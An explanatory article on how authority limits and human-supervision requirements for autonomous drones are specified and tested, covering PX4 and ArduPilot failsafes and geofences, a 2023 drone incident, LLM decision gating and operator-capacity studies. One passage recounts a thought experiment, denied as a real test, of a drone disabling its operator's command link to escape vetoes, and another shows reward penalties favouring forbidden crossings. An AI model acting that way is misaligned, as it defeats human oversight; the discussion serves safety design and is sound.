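# Human supervision and authority limits in autonomous drone navigation: how they are specified and tested in simulation

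## How a drone navigates and how a person can overrule it

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose onboard software works out its position, chooses where it should go next and flies it there without a person steering. Rescue teams use such drones to look for missing people, and companies use them to inspect infrastructure and deliver parcels. Two kinds of rule usually apply to these drones. An authority limit restricts what the software may decide or do without a person's approval, such as where it may fly or when it may change its mission. A supervision requirement specifies what a person must be able to notice, decide and do during the flight.

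Both kinds of rule are easier to write than to check. A breach may occur only under a certain combination of wind, timing, settings and human error, and searching for that combination with a real aircraft is slow and can hurt someone. Researchers therefore do much of the searching in simulators, but they must then work out when a simulated flight is a fair guide to a real one.

On the ground, a remote pilot can take direct control of a drone in flight, while a supervisor watches one or more drones that navigate by themselves and may step in. In a small team, the same person often does both jobs.

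### Two layers of software

Most autonomous drones run two layers of software. The lower layer, called the autopilot or flight controller, reads the sensors, keeps the aircraft level and controls the motors, all under strict real-time deadlines. PX4 and ArduPilot, both open source, are among the most widely used autopilots, according to *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026).

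The upper layer, the mission software, decides where the drone should go. It often runs on a second onboard machine, the companion computer, which PX4's *Basic Concepts* describes as a general-purpose platform for networking and computer vision. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides an autonomous drone's work into modules for perception, localisation and mapping, planning, control, and communication. In its example of an automatic landing, a learned vision module finds a printed marker in the camera image, a planner computes a path down to it around any obstacles, and a control module turns the path into commands for the autopilot. Some research systems also use a language model to turn a written request into waypoints, the map points the drone is to visit.

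Mission software is commonly a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rule. A team at the University of Notre Dame, with partners elsewhere, builds such a system for search and rescue with several drones at once. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's takeoff state, in which a drone climbs to a preset altitude and then switches to another state, such as flying to a waypoint. In the search state, the software uses computer vision to look for objects and can decide for itself to follow a person it has found.

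The two layers communicate through a message protocol, usually MAVLink. In PX4's Offboard mode, the mission software sends a rapid stream of target positions, velocities or attitudes (the aircraft's tilt angles), and the autopilot flies to each. These targets don't include the reasons they were chosen, so if the vision module mistakes a shadow for a person, the autopilot can't distinguish the resulting target from any other. Only a separate rule about where the drone may go can stop the aircraft from following it.

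Learned software mostly runs in the upper layer, though this division is becoming less strict. PX4 version 1.17 added an experimental way for a neural network to control the drone from the flight controller itself.

Because the layers exchange messages, a developer can leave both unchanged and run the real flight software against a simulated aircraft in a simulated world. This is called software-in-the-loop simulation, and it has become easy to set up. In PX4 version 1.18, one command starts a simulated vehicle on an ordinary computer. Jiang and colleagues put software-in-the-loop simulation first in a sequence of four stages. In the second stage, the physical flight controller joins the simulation. The drone then flies in a confined space, such as a netted arena, and finally in the open. Jiang and colleagues also observe that many commercial developers skip the early stages and go straight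 to real flights because they lack time or equipment.

### Flight modes, failsafes and geofences

The autopilot is always in a flight mode, which determines what commands it accepts and from whom. According to ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*, its multirotor software has 25 modes, about ten of which are in regular use. The choice of mode can greatly change what a drone does when the pilot lets go of the sticks. In PX4's Position mode, a manual mode, the drone brakes and stays where it is, even in wind. In Stabilized mode, another manual mode, it only levels itself, according to PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*. It keeps its momentum, drifts with the wind and does not hold its altitude.

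In Stabilized mode, the throttle stick's position goes almost directly to the motors, according to PX4's *Manual/Stabilized Mode (Multicopter)*. With the default settings, a centred stick gives roughly the thrust needed to hover. Holding the stick slightly above centre gives slightly more thrust, so the drone climbs for as long as the stick stays there.

A failsafe is an automatic response to a fault, such as a lost radio link. When the transmitter's signal stops, PX4 waits for a short timeout, during which a drone under manual control keeps flying by the last stick position it received. The drone then hovers for a set number of seconds, and if the signal has not come back, it carries out the action the operator chose beforehand. A common choice is Return mode, in which the drone climbs to a safe height, flies home and lands. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the hover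 gives the user time to notice the failsafe and override it by changing mode from the transmitter or a ground station; moving the sticks during the hover has no effect. When two failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the more severe action.

Mission software can have its own failsafes, which must be compatible with the autopilot's. Chambers and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that reacts after 60 seconds without a signal, running beneath mission software that reacts after 20. This gives the mission software 40 seconds to recover or change the mission before the autopilot takes over. Shortening the autopilot's delay to 15 seconds would remove that opportunity, even with no change to the mission software.

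A geofence is a boundary stored in software, together with an action for the drone to take when it reaches that boundary. PX4 offers a simple version, a cylinder around the launch point with a maximum radius and height, and a more elaborate one made of circles and polygons that the operator draws on a map. In the procedure in PX4's *Geofence*, the operator draws the shapes, uploads them to the drone, and then chooses the response to a breach on a separate settings page. The options include a warning, hovering, returning, landing and terminating the flight. Another option, "None", makes the autopilot ignore the breach, so a correctly drawn fence can appear on the operator's map and have no effect on the aircraft. ArduPilot also has separate settings for turning fences on and choosing the action.

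Even when a geofence works, PX4 responds only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds a second, inner fence that triggers earlier, which is one of several ways to enforce a limit before the drone exceeds it.

### Two ways for a person to step in

A person can control the drone through a hand-held transmitter or a ground-station screen. The transmitter has sticks and switches, and its radio signal goes to the autopilot without passing through the mission software. The screen shows a map and lets the person send plans and commands. In the Notre Dame system, people normally use the screen to set goals and send missions over a mesh radio network, and they use the transmitter to fly one drone by hand. A single press on the screen can order every drone home.

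The pilot can use the transmitter's switches to change the flight mode, send the drone home or, as a last resort, kill the motors. PX4's kill switch stops the motors immediately and the drone falls, though the pilot can restart them within five seconds.

A person can also override the drone by moving the sticks. For years, a large enough stick movement during an automatic flight put a PX4 multirotor into Position mode by default, except while the drone was dealing with a critically low battery, according to PX4's *Return Mode*. That rule measured how far the stick was from centre, so a stick resting slightly off centre could accidentally trigger an override. Since version 1.18, from late 2026, PX4 has instead measured how fast the stick moves, on the reasoning that a quick movement is deliberate. Operators can tune the threshold or switch the feature off.

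An override can still fail. PX4 refuses to switch to a mode whose conditions are not met, such as one that needs a position fix when the drone has none. ArduPilot goes further on multirotors and blocks mode changes while the drone is outside its fence. This is defensible because a confused pilot can make a breach worse, but it means that in some ordinary configurations the pilot cannot always take over. The command also has to reach the drone. In 2022 a commercial pilot reportedly lost control of a drone through connection trouble after a mode switch, and the drone then hit a crewed aircraft that was fighting a wildfire.

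### The climb to 734 feet

In spring 2023, one of the Notre Dame team's drones left its route during a test flight and climbed to 734 feet (about 224 metres) above the ground, exceeding the legal limit of 400 feet. The team reported the incident to the regulator and later developed a testing method based on it and similar events. Chambers and colleagues reconstructed the flight from its logs.

The south-west corner of the planned route crossed a geofence, and the remote pilot had not set an action for a breach before takeoff. By default, PX4 starts the motors only when the throttle stick is fully down, but if the stick stayed there, the drone would descend straight to the ground when the pilot took over by hand. The team's procedure therefore required the pilot to move the stick to the middle during takeoff, in case of an emergency. On this flight the pilot left it just above the middle.

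The error did no harm while the drone flew itself. When the drone reached the geofence, the breach triggered no action. The drone switched to Stabilized mode, but the published account gives no cause for the switch. The stick now controlled the thrust, and the drone climbed rapidly and headed north, away from its route. Stabilized mode does not correct for momentum or wind, and the team suspected that wind played a part. The pilot lost track of where the drone was going after the breach and did not act in time.

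Chambers and colleagues list the pilot's mistakes but call it "very shortsighted" to blame the operator. When analyzing the flight, it is more useful to ask whether anyone had stated a limit, whether anything enforced it, and whether the person in charge could have acted in time. These questions have different answers and point to different remedies.

The law set a ceiling and the team had drawn a geofence, but the drone took off on a mission that conflicted with the geofence. PX4 checks a mission against its geofences before starting it, but only if the mission is stored on the autopilot. In Offboard mode, separate software sends targets during the flight, so the autopilot never has a whole route to check. The Notre Dame software flies in Offboard mode, which may be why the conflict wasn't caught. A check in the mission software, which has the whole route before takeoff, would fix this.

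The fence was not enforced because its action was set to "None". Entering the 400-foot ceiling in PX4's basic fence would not have helped, because the same setting controls what happens when the drone passes either the maximum radius or the maximum height. The drone would have flown through the ceiling just as it flew through the side.

It is harder to judge whether the pilot could have acted in time. Switching to Hold mode, in which the drone stops and hovers, would in principle have ended the climb. But the pilot first had to notice that the flight mode had changed, and then work out that the drone was rising because a stick had been in the wrong position since takeoff. A 2020 crash, which Chambers and colleagues describe in their later paper, began in a similar way. Poor GPS and compass signals made a drone drop out of position control by itself, and its operator did not realize this at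 first.

The procedure made the throttle error likely. In field tests, pilots almost always remembered to move the stick but often left it slightly out of position, which they attributed to the stress and workload of watching several drones take off together. A reminder would have done little, since they were already remembering, so the team reprogrammed the takeoff to work with the stick in the middle from the start and added an alert for a stick left anywhere else. PX4's newer rule about stick speed would probably not have prevented the climb, because it governs how a pilot takes over from an automatic mode. Stabilized mode is manual, so the autopilot follows the stick wherever it is.

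A few months later, on 3 August 2023, another test flight by the same team had a wrong altitude reading. The mission gave its heights in metres above sea level, and on the way home the drone headed for a waypoint that the team's report called "alarmingly close to the ground". This time the remote pilot noticed and took control at once. The drone survived only because somebody was watching, since the software had kept following its plan towards the ground. A log that recorded only whether the aircraft came home intact would have shown a success.

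## What counts as a limit on a drone's authority

The drone that headed for the ground in August 2023 had a faulty plan, but its software had not made a decision that belonged to a person. A drone can also fly safely while its software makes a decision that a person should have made.

A complete authority limit specifies a decision or action, when the software may take it alone, and who can approve it in other circumstances. Nobody on the team can approve some actions, such as flying above the legal maximum height. The software breaches the limit when it takes the action outside the permitted circumstances without approval.

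Therefore, if two flights take the same detour and the supervisor approved it on just one of them, the other contains a breach. The two cannot be distinguished by position alone, so the trace, which is the time-stamped record of a flight, must also include approvals.

The limit is also separate from whatever enforces it: the legal ceiling still applied during the climb to 734 feet.

### Ability, penalties and responsibility

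A limit on a drone's authority is a rule about what it may do, which is different from a limit on its ability. A drone whose battery lasts twenty minutes cannot search a distant valley, but a larger battery would remove that restriction, whereas a rule against entering the valley would still apply. PX4 blocks entry to a mode that needs a position fix when the drone has none, which is also a limit on ability. Designers can use a limit on ability to enforce a rule, as when a tether keeps a drone within a certain radius. It still helps to write the rule down, because someone may later remove the tether.

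Penalties discourage a behaviour without forbidding it, though they are easy to mistake for limits. Developers of learned software often subtract points during training when the software does something they want it to avoid. Suppose a delivery drone earns 10 points for each parcel delivered on time and loses 3 for crossing a forbidden zone. If going round the zone would make the parcel late, crossing earns 7 points and going round earns none, so the training favours crossing. A penalty above 10 points would make the training favour going round, but it would not give the software a rule about when it needs approval, and the trained behaviour might not hold in situations unlike those in the training.

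A fictional story from 2023 became a popular illustration of this problem. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that lost points for harming the operator who kept stopping it from completing its task. In his account, the drone then attacked the equipment that carried the operator's commands, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Some media outlets reported this as the result of a simulation. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that "We've never run that experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). He called it a thought experiment from outside the military, and an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service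 had run such a simulation.

The story's logic is sound, though it is not evidence of how any drone behaves. The penalty covered one way of escaping the operator's veto but not another, cutting the link. Cutting the link helps only if the software treats silence as permission. If the drone had needed approval before acting, losing the link would have left it without permission. A limit that depends on approval should therefore specify what the software does when no answer comes. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer interviewed for the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, said that designers in practice add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first. Such a backup enforces a limit from outside the learned software.

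Making a person legally responsible for a flight does not limit the software's authority. The law may hold a remote pilot responsible for a drone that the pilot had no practical way of stopping. Still, software should not have authority over decisions it cannot make competently, and people should not have to answer for decisions they had neither the right nor the means to change.

### What limits restrict

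Regulators often grade a whole system by how much it leaves to a person. The European aviation regulator, EASA, uses levels from 0 to 3. At Level 2, an AI-based system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels help regulators decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but a tester can't use them to determine whether a Level 2 drone may leave its search area to follow someone. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, similarly criticized older scales of autonomy for having a fixed number of levels and no rules for switching between them. Limits on particular decisions are easier to test, and they fall into roughly five kinds.

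| What the limit restricts | Example of a limit | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Place and speed | Stay inside the search area, and below 5 metres per second near people | The drone crosses the boundary without approval |
| Kinds of action | Do not deliver a flotation device until the supervisor confirms the victim | The drone starts the delivery while the request is still waiting |
| Changes to the mission | Ask before searching an area that is not in the plan | The software adds an area by itself |
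| Battery and time | Spend no more than five minutes on unplanned detours | Three detours of two minutes each |
| The limits themselves | Only the supervisor may enlarge the search area | The mission software redraws the boundary |

Limits on place and speed are the simplest to check, since a tester can compare the drone's recorded motion with a boundary or a speed limit. An unauthorized change to the mission may not show in the recorded motion at first, because a drone that has wrongly given itself a new task can keep flying in the same direction. Testers can catch the change only if the software records the drone's decisions as well as its movements. Battery use and flight time add up, so a series of short detours can together exceed a limit on either.

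The limit in the last row protects all the others. A boundary restricts the mission software very little if the software can edit the boundary or the settings that determine what happens there.

### Permissions that change in flight

Many limits should be adjustable during a flight. A supervisor may trust a drone's vision software in clear daylight but have good reason to doubt it in fog. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) present a way to describe such changes, based on their work on DroneResponse, an emergency-response system developed at Notre Dame. Each role a drone can take on, such as searching or tracking, has a set of permissions. The software checks the relevant permission before making a decision, and a person can change the permission during the mission.

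The main example is a drone that has spotted a possible victim in a river. If it has permission to track without confirmation, it starts tracking once its confidence passes a threshold, and it informs the other drones. Without that permission, it first asks a person to look at the image. A supervisor who has seen the software identify objects accurately can grant the permission, and can withdraw it in weather the vision model was not trained for. Finer adjustments are also possible, such as raising the confidence threshold or narrowing the range of altitudes the drone may choose from.

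Changing a permission differs from giving an order. Suppose a drone tracking a victim runs low on battery and the other drones select a replacement. A supervisor who assigns a different drone has overruled one choice, but the drones may still choose next time. If the supervisor withdraws the permission to select replacements, every later choice has to go to a person. People can also simply add information. In a firefighting example, firefighters report smoke from another part of the building, and the drones replan on their own.

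Agrawal and colleagues also wrote 17 questions for developers to ask a system's future users. Several concern limits: what the drone may decide under normal conditions; what constraints come from safety, ethics, regulation or lack of trust; and whether a person must change a permission during the flight or a fixed rule can do it. They derived the scheme from five uses, mostly developed within their own group, and applied it to a sixth using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters. They had not yet tried it on physical drones. Their work shows that adjustable limits can be written down clearly, but it does not show whether a busy supervisor can keep track of them. They cite earlier research in which frequent changes of autonomy level left operators less aware of the situation.

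### Who may choose the operating mode

Once permissions can change, someone must have the authority to change them. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) treats this as a second level of authority. In its example, a landing might have three operating modes: the operator flies the drone down by hand, the drone lands automatically with no possibility of intervention, or it lands automatically while the operator keeps a veto. Each mode divides authority differently, but does not determine who selects the mode. The operator and the software may select different modes, so the system needs a procedure for deciding between them.

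Tessier and Dehais describe three arrangements for who may change the software's level of autonomy. If only the software may change it, reactions can be fast, but an operator can't take over when the software seems to be wrong. If only the operator may change it, the operator can always take over, but may do so too slowly or by mistake. If both may change it, each can make up for the other's weaknesses, but the designer must decide who prevails when they disagree.

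They describe such disagreements by defining authority as a relation between two agents over a resource that both could use. The weakest grade is access, which lets an agent use the resource when it is free. An agent with pre-emption can take the resource from the other. An agent with a control guarantee can also keep it, because the other cannot take it back. If the resource is the drone's flight path, a pilot who can take over by moving the sticks has pre-emption. When ArduPilot blocks mode changes outside the fence, the software has something close to a control guarantee against the pilot. The relation holds between particular agents, so the same software might have to yield to the remote pilot but not to a supervisor watching from elsewhere.

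Trouble is likely when the operator and the robot can each take control from the other. In an experiment at a French aerospace institute, 13 people supervised a ground robot that was searching for targets. When it found one, the operator had to take manual control and identify the target. At that moment the experimenter triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure began to take the robot back to base. The battery icon changed colour, the mode indicator blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the screen displayed a message about the return. Eye-tracking data showed that nine of the 13 were concentrating on the video and missed all of these changes. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot was still attempting to return to base.

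In a second experiment, with 11 people, the interface replaced the video for four seconds with a message explaining the failure and the return. Nine people immediately let the robot return. The other two understood what was happening but thought they had enough time to finish. The message had cleared up their misunderstanding but had not settled who was entitled to decide. These were small trials with a ground robot, but a drone's low-battery failsafe can create the same conflict.

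A rule about who chooses the mode could need another rule about who may change it, and so on. In practice, the developer, the organisation that operates the drone and the regulator set the last of these rules before takeoff.

### Cognition Envelopes

A drone can stay inside its geofence with plenty of battery left and still abandon a promising search because an AI model misread a photograph. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal et al., 2026) proposes a way to limit such decisions. Ordinary safety envelopes restrict physical quantities such as the drone's position, while a Cognition Envelope restricts which conclusions of a language or vision-language model the drone may act on without human involvement.

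The formal definition has five parts, written ⟨*d, e, M, s, G*⟩. The decision *d* is what the AI model proposes to do. The evidence *e* is the other information available at that moment. An external model *M*, separate from the AI model, evaluates *d* against *e* and produces a signal *s* = *M*(*d, e*), for instance a score. The gating rule *G* uses *s* to determine whether the drone may carry out the decision or must defer it, revise it or refer it to a person. The separation matters because an AI model that reviews its own plan may repeat the mistake behind it. That argument is plausible, but the team did not compare external review with self-review.

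In their example, a drone looking for a lost person photographs an object that might be a clue. A chain of AI steps describes the object, rates its relevance, proposes areas to search next, and decides whether to assign the task to that drone, pass it to the other drones or consult an operator. For a missing elderly man who wore glasses, the software rated a broken pair on a rock as highly relevant and proposed searching two sections of trail and part of a lake. Those areas are the decision *d*. The envelope determines whether the software may send a drone there on its own authority, even if the areas are safe to fly over.

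The external model consists of a probability model and a cost check. The probability model divides the map into small cells. For each cell *c*, it estimates *R*(*c*), how easily the missing person could have reached the cell since the last sighting, given the terrain and the person's condition. It also estimates *A*(*c*), how strongly features such as trails, shorelines and buildings tend to attract someone like the missing person. The cell's score is *p*(*c*) = *R*(*c*) × *A*(*c*). The model adds up these scores over each search area, divides by the number of unsearched cells so that large areas gain no advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives each area its score *q*.

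The gate then checks the proposed area's percentile rank among all areas and the ratio of its score to the best score, ρ = *q*(proposed) / *q*(best). Rank alone could mislead because, if one area holds nearly all the probability, the runner-up ranks high even though the person is very unlikely to be there. The gate accepts a plan if both numbers reach their acceptance thresholds. If the plan falls short but at least one number reaches an alert threshold, a human reviewer checks it. The gate rejects all other plans.

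The thresholds depend on how uncertain the probability model is, measured by normalised entropy, *H* = −Σ *q* log *q* / log *N*, where *N* is the number of areas. *H* is 0 when all the probability lies in one area and 1 when it is spread evenly. Each threshold changes linearly from a strict value at *H* = 0 to a loose one at *H* = 1. This is meant to send more borderline plans to a person when the model is uncertain. But the acceptance thresholds loosen as well, so the software can also act alone in more cases when the model is most uncertain. That may be reasonable if all the areas really are equally promising, but it is harder to justify if the probabilities are even because the data are poor.

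The cost check estimates the time and battery power a plan would use. A search in a plausible place may still need approval if it would occupy a drone for too long.

The team tested the probability model on ten search scenarios, two for each of five US regions. One scenario in each pair drew on a news report of a real search, and the other was hypothetical. Three people who had not worked on the clue-analysis software or the probability model wrote the scenarios. Each scenario had seven variants, including a distorted image of the clue, an irrelevant object, changed weather and two clues placed far from the last sighting. Testing each variant at five elapsed times, from 10 to 90 minutes, would give 350 tests, but the results add up to 360.

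The AI steps dismissed all ten irrelevant objects and recognized 47 of 50 relevant ones. The team concluded that choosing where to search needed outside checking more than interpreting clues did. Before the probability model was updated for the new clue, the gate accepted 53% of plans when the clue lay in the expected area, sent 43% to a person and rejected 5%. When the clue was far away, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a person and rejected 44%.

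Once the model included the clue, acceptances rose for both near and distant clues. They should rise if the clue is genuine, since a dropped glove suggests that its owner passed that way. But the check also becomes less independent, because the AI's own relevance rating triggers the update. If the AI mistakes litter for a clue, the probabilities rise around the litter and the resulting plan is more likely to pass. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that shared evidence can bias the envelope. They call the cost check essential when approvals are high, but give no results for it.

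The percentages measure how often the gate intervened, but not how often it was right to, because the team did not compare the plans with the missing person's true location or an expert's choice. The tests also used written scenarios and a GPT-4 model that is now outdated. A newer model would probably propose better plans, but the case for a limit would remain, because even a good plan may commit a scarce drone when the search leader would want to make that decision.

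### When limits conflict

Suppose a drone must stay inside its operational volume, the block of airspace approved for its flight, but can only keep clear of an approaching helicopter by leaving that volume. If the limit has no exception for this, leaving is a breach, even though it is the right thing to do. Testers should record it as a breach, because they can't test a limit that people can reinterpret after every flight. The breach is then a reason to change the limit.

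US rules for small drones let the remote pilot in command deviate from them as far as an in-flight emergency requires, but this permission applies only to a person. To give the software similar authority, the operator has to write the exception in advance, including what counts as an approaching aircraft, how far the drone may go and when it must come back. However, if the onboard camera alone can trigger the exception, mistaking a bird for a helicopter is enough to let the drone leave its permitted area.

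A return-home failsafe can also cause a problem when the direct route home crosses a forbidden zone. The operator chose the return action before takeoff, but that does not mean they approved flying through the zone. If a lost radio link triggered the failsafe, the software cannot contact the operator for a decision. The operator therefore has to resolve the conflict during planning, by finding a route home around the zone from every part of the mission or, where no such route exists, by choosing another response, such as landing.

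Sometimes people want to prevent a drone's low-battery return. Agrawal and colleagues describe a search for someone who has fallen overboard, based on discussions with the US Navy. If a drone that can float finds the victim and no other drone or rescue unit is near, the system switches off the return. The drone stays until its power runs out, then lands on the water and serves as a beacon. The designers decided beforehand that finding the victim outweighs saving the drone, but a person can switch the return back on.

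In the worst case, limits conflict and leave the drone no permitted action. Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres from people and inside a narrow operational volume. If people walk towards it from both ends, hovering would let them come too close, and leaving would take it outside the volume. The operator can prepare by ranking the limits. PX4 takes the more severe of two failsafe actions, but this does not replace ranking the limits, because it ranks responses without regard to the circumstances. Terminating the flight ranks as more severe than returning home even above a crowd, where it could be far more dangerous.

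When a drone has to break one of two limits, a tester can fail the software for breaking the more important one only if the limits have been ranked. Without a ranking, the specification is at fault, whichever limit the drone breaks.

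## What it means to require human supervision

A limit that refers a decision to a person gives no protection if that person is looking elsewhere, misunderstands the question or answers too late. Supervision therefore needs its own requirements, and "a human shall supervise the flight" is too vague to serve as a requirement.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators usually use one of three labels to describe a person's role in an automated decision. With a human in the loop, the software cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can intervene during the flight.

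The labels fit single decisions better than whole drones. A rescue drone may start tracking a swimmer with a human on the loop but still need approval before it drops a flotation device. If the supervisor withdraws permission to track during the mission, the tracking decision moves from on the loop to in the loop.

They also describe an arrangement without showing whether it works. Suppose a drone sends its supervisor a request every 20 seconds, and each request takes a minute to review carefully. The supervisor is in the loop but can keep up only by approving requests unread. On-the-loop supervision can also be ineffective. During the climb to 734 feet, a remote pilot was on duty with a transmitter but had lost track of where the aircraft was going. Human-factors researchers would say this pilot was "out of the loop", even though the design placed the pilot on the loop. They use the phrase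 for a person's state of attention, while engineers use it for a division of work.

Some designs don't fit neatly under one label. For example, software might announce a detour and take it unless the supervisor vetoes it within ten seconds. This treats silence as consent, and whether ten seconds is enough depends on what else the supervisor is doing.

### Five conditions for a successful intervention

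An intervention can work only if the supervisor is told that something is wrong, understands it, has time to act, has a working command, and has the authority to use it.

Displaying information on a screen is not enough to count as telling the operator. In the French ground-robot experiment, most operators missed changes that were on the display, yet someone reading a log of what the screen showed would have had reason to think that they all knew.

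Understanding means knowing what the drone is doing, why, and what it will do next. A low-battery warning is little help if the supervisor doesn't know the drone is about to turn for home. The climb to 734 feet was hard to stop partly because this understanding was missing.

The time a supervisor has to intervene runs from the moment they could first notice the problem to the last moment when a command could still prevent the harm. Designers can lengthen it by making the alarm sound earlier or the drone fly more slowly.

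A command works if it reaches the drone over the radio, the drone accepts it in its current flight mode, and it has the effect the supervisor expects. A supervisor can be left without a working command when PX4 refuses a mode whose conditions are not met, or when ArduPilot blocks mode changes while the drone is outside the fence. A working command can still be useless, for example if the only one available sends the drone home through a zone it has to avoid.

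Authority is the easiest condition to forget because engineers can't see it in the software. A junior operator with a working stop button still lacks authority if they must telephone the incident commander before ending a search, and the call uses up the time available to act. An operator who expects trouble for every unnecessary landing may also hesitate. The organisation should therefore write down who may stop a flight and make clear that nobody will be punished for a reasonable stop that turns out to have been unnecessary.

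An intervention succeeds only if all five conditions hold. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real failures are not independent, since losing the radio link removes both the supervisor's view of the flight and the means of changing it. But the calculation shows why a good result on one condition is weak evidence that the whole intervention would work. For example, a test in which a program sends the override at the right moment tests the override command but not the human supervisor.

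### How far a drone travels while a person reacts

The time condition is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 15 metres per second. Its supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the problem and 3 to decide what to do, and the command takes another 2 to send and arrive. In those 8 seconds the drone covers 15 × 8 = 120 metres. It then brakes at 3 m/s², which takes another 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. The drone stops 157.5 metres from where it was when the problem first became visible.

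In general, for speed *v*, total reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

At this speed, the drone covers most of its stopping distance while the operator reacts and the link transmits the command. Halving the reaction time would shorten the stopping distance by 60 metres, while doubling the braking rate would shorten it by less than 19. Speed matters most because it affects both the reaction distance and the braking distance. If the warning comes 100 metres before the boundary and the reaction still takes 8 seconds, the drone must be flying at about 10.3 m/s or less to stop in time.

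An alarm that sounds when the drone reaches its geofence is therefore too late for a supervisor to keep it inside. The alarm would have to sound at least 157.5 metres before the geofence, with a further margin for wind and position error. Software that starts braking within half a second needs only 45 metres.

The 8-second figure also depends on the supervisor watching the right drone. A person who looks at four drones in turn, for 10 seconds each, is away from any one of them for 30 seconds. Without an alarm, a drone at 15 m/s can travel 450 metres in that time before the supervisor starts to react. If a helicopter approaches the drone head-on at 60 m/s, the gap between them closes at 75 m/s and shrinks by 600 metres in 8 seconds.

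Warning earlier causes more false alarms. A drone surveying a field may fly towards the boundary and turn back a hundred times in a morning. An alarm set 160 metres from the boundary would sound on many of those legs, and the supervisor would soon learn to ignore it.

### How many drones one person can handle

Companies want one person to supervise several drones, because staff cost more than batteries. Robotics researchers estimate the possible number with a quantity called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich set out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a drone keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. Then

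fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a drone can fly alone for 280 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300 / 20 = 15. While one drone flies alone, the supervisor can give 20 seconds to each of 14 others and return just as the first needs attention again.

This fan-out is an optimistic upper limit, because it assumes that the supervisor is busy every second of the shift, switches between drones instantly and always notices at once that a drone needs help. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to recall what a drone was doing before dealing with it, the interaction takes 30 seconds instead of 20 and the fan-out drops to about 10.

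Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included waiting times in their estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise. A drone waits while the operator gets reoriented, while other drones are ahead of it in the queue, and while the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. In their simulation of several identical drones on independent tasks, including these waits cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators not noticing. The cut was still 36% when the software acted unless the operator objected, which should have removed most of the queuing.

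Fan-out understates the danger of simultaneous alarms because it is calculated as if requests came one after another. Drones that share a radio network, a weather front or a software version tend to get into trouble together. If five drones raise an alarm at once and each takes 20 seconds to sort out, the fifth waits 80 seconds, during which it could fly 1,200 metres at 15 m/s. If no drone can safely wait more than 30 seconds, the supervisor reaches the second in time, after 20 seconds, but reaches the third too late, after 40. A supervisor who can handle 15 drones on an ordinary day can therefore handle only two when they all raise alarms at once.

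The number of simultaneous alarms a supervisor can handle depends far more on how long each drone can wait safely than on how fast the supervisor works. If each alarm takes 20 seconds to resolve and each drone can stop and hover safely for five minutes, the supervisor can handle 16 alarms, because the last one waits the full five minutes. A supervisor who worked twice as fast, with drones that could wait only 30 seconds, could handle four.

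### What experiments with people have found

These calculations treat a person as a server with a fixed speed. Experiments in simulators show when that is a bad approximation.

Overload is one such case. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while also handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their situation awareness. The results suggested that performance decays once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. The 70% threshold is more useful for delivery drones than the number 16, which came from a military task with vehicles that did not have to return. The threshold would reduce the 15 drones in the example above to 10, before any allowance for waiting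 or emergencies.

Automation can reduce a pilot's workload, but different kinds help with different tasks. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang asked 36 licensed pilots to fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to complete the route, search for targets and watch for system faults. Some had no help, some had an audio alert for faults, and some had an autopilot. Both aids improved overall performance. The alert helped pilots catch faults and complete the mission, while the autopilot also freed them to find more targets.

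The aids in that study were reliable. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, on aids that made mistakes. When an aid gave false alarms, people handled system failures worse because they became less willing to act on the alarm. When it missed failures, their other tasks suffered because they had to keep checking the gauges themselves. A designer who moves a boundary alarm further out to gain time may therefore lose some of that time if false alarms make supervisors slower to respond.

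Too little work also causes problems. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants used a multi-vehicle simulator for four hours. The vehicles largely organised themselves and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time, and their ability to sustain attention declined during the session.

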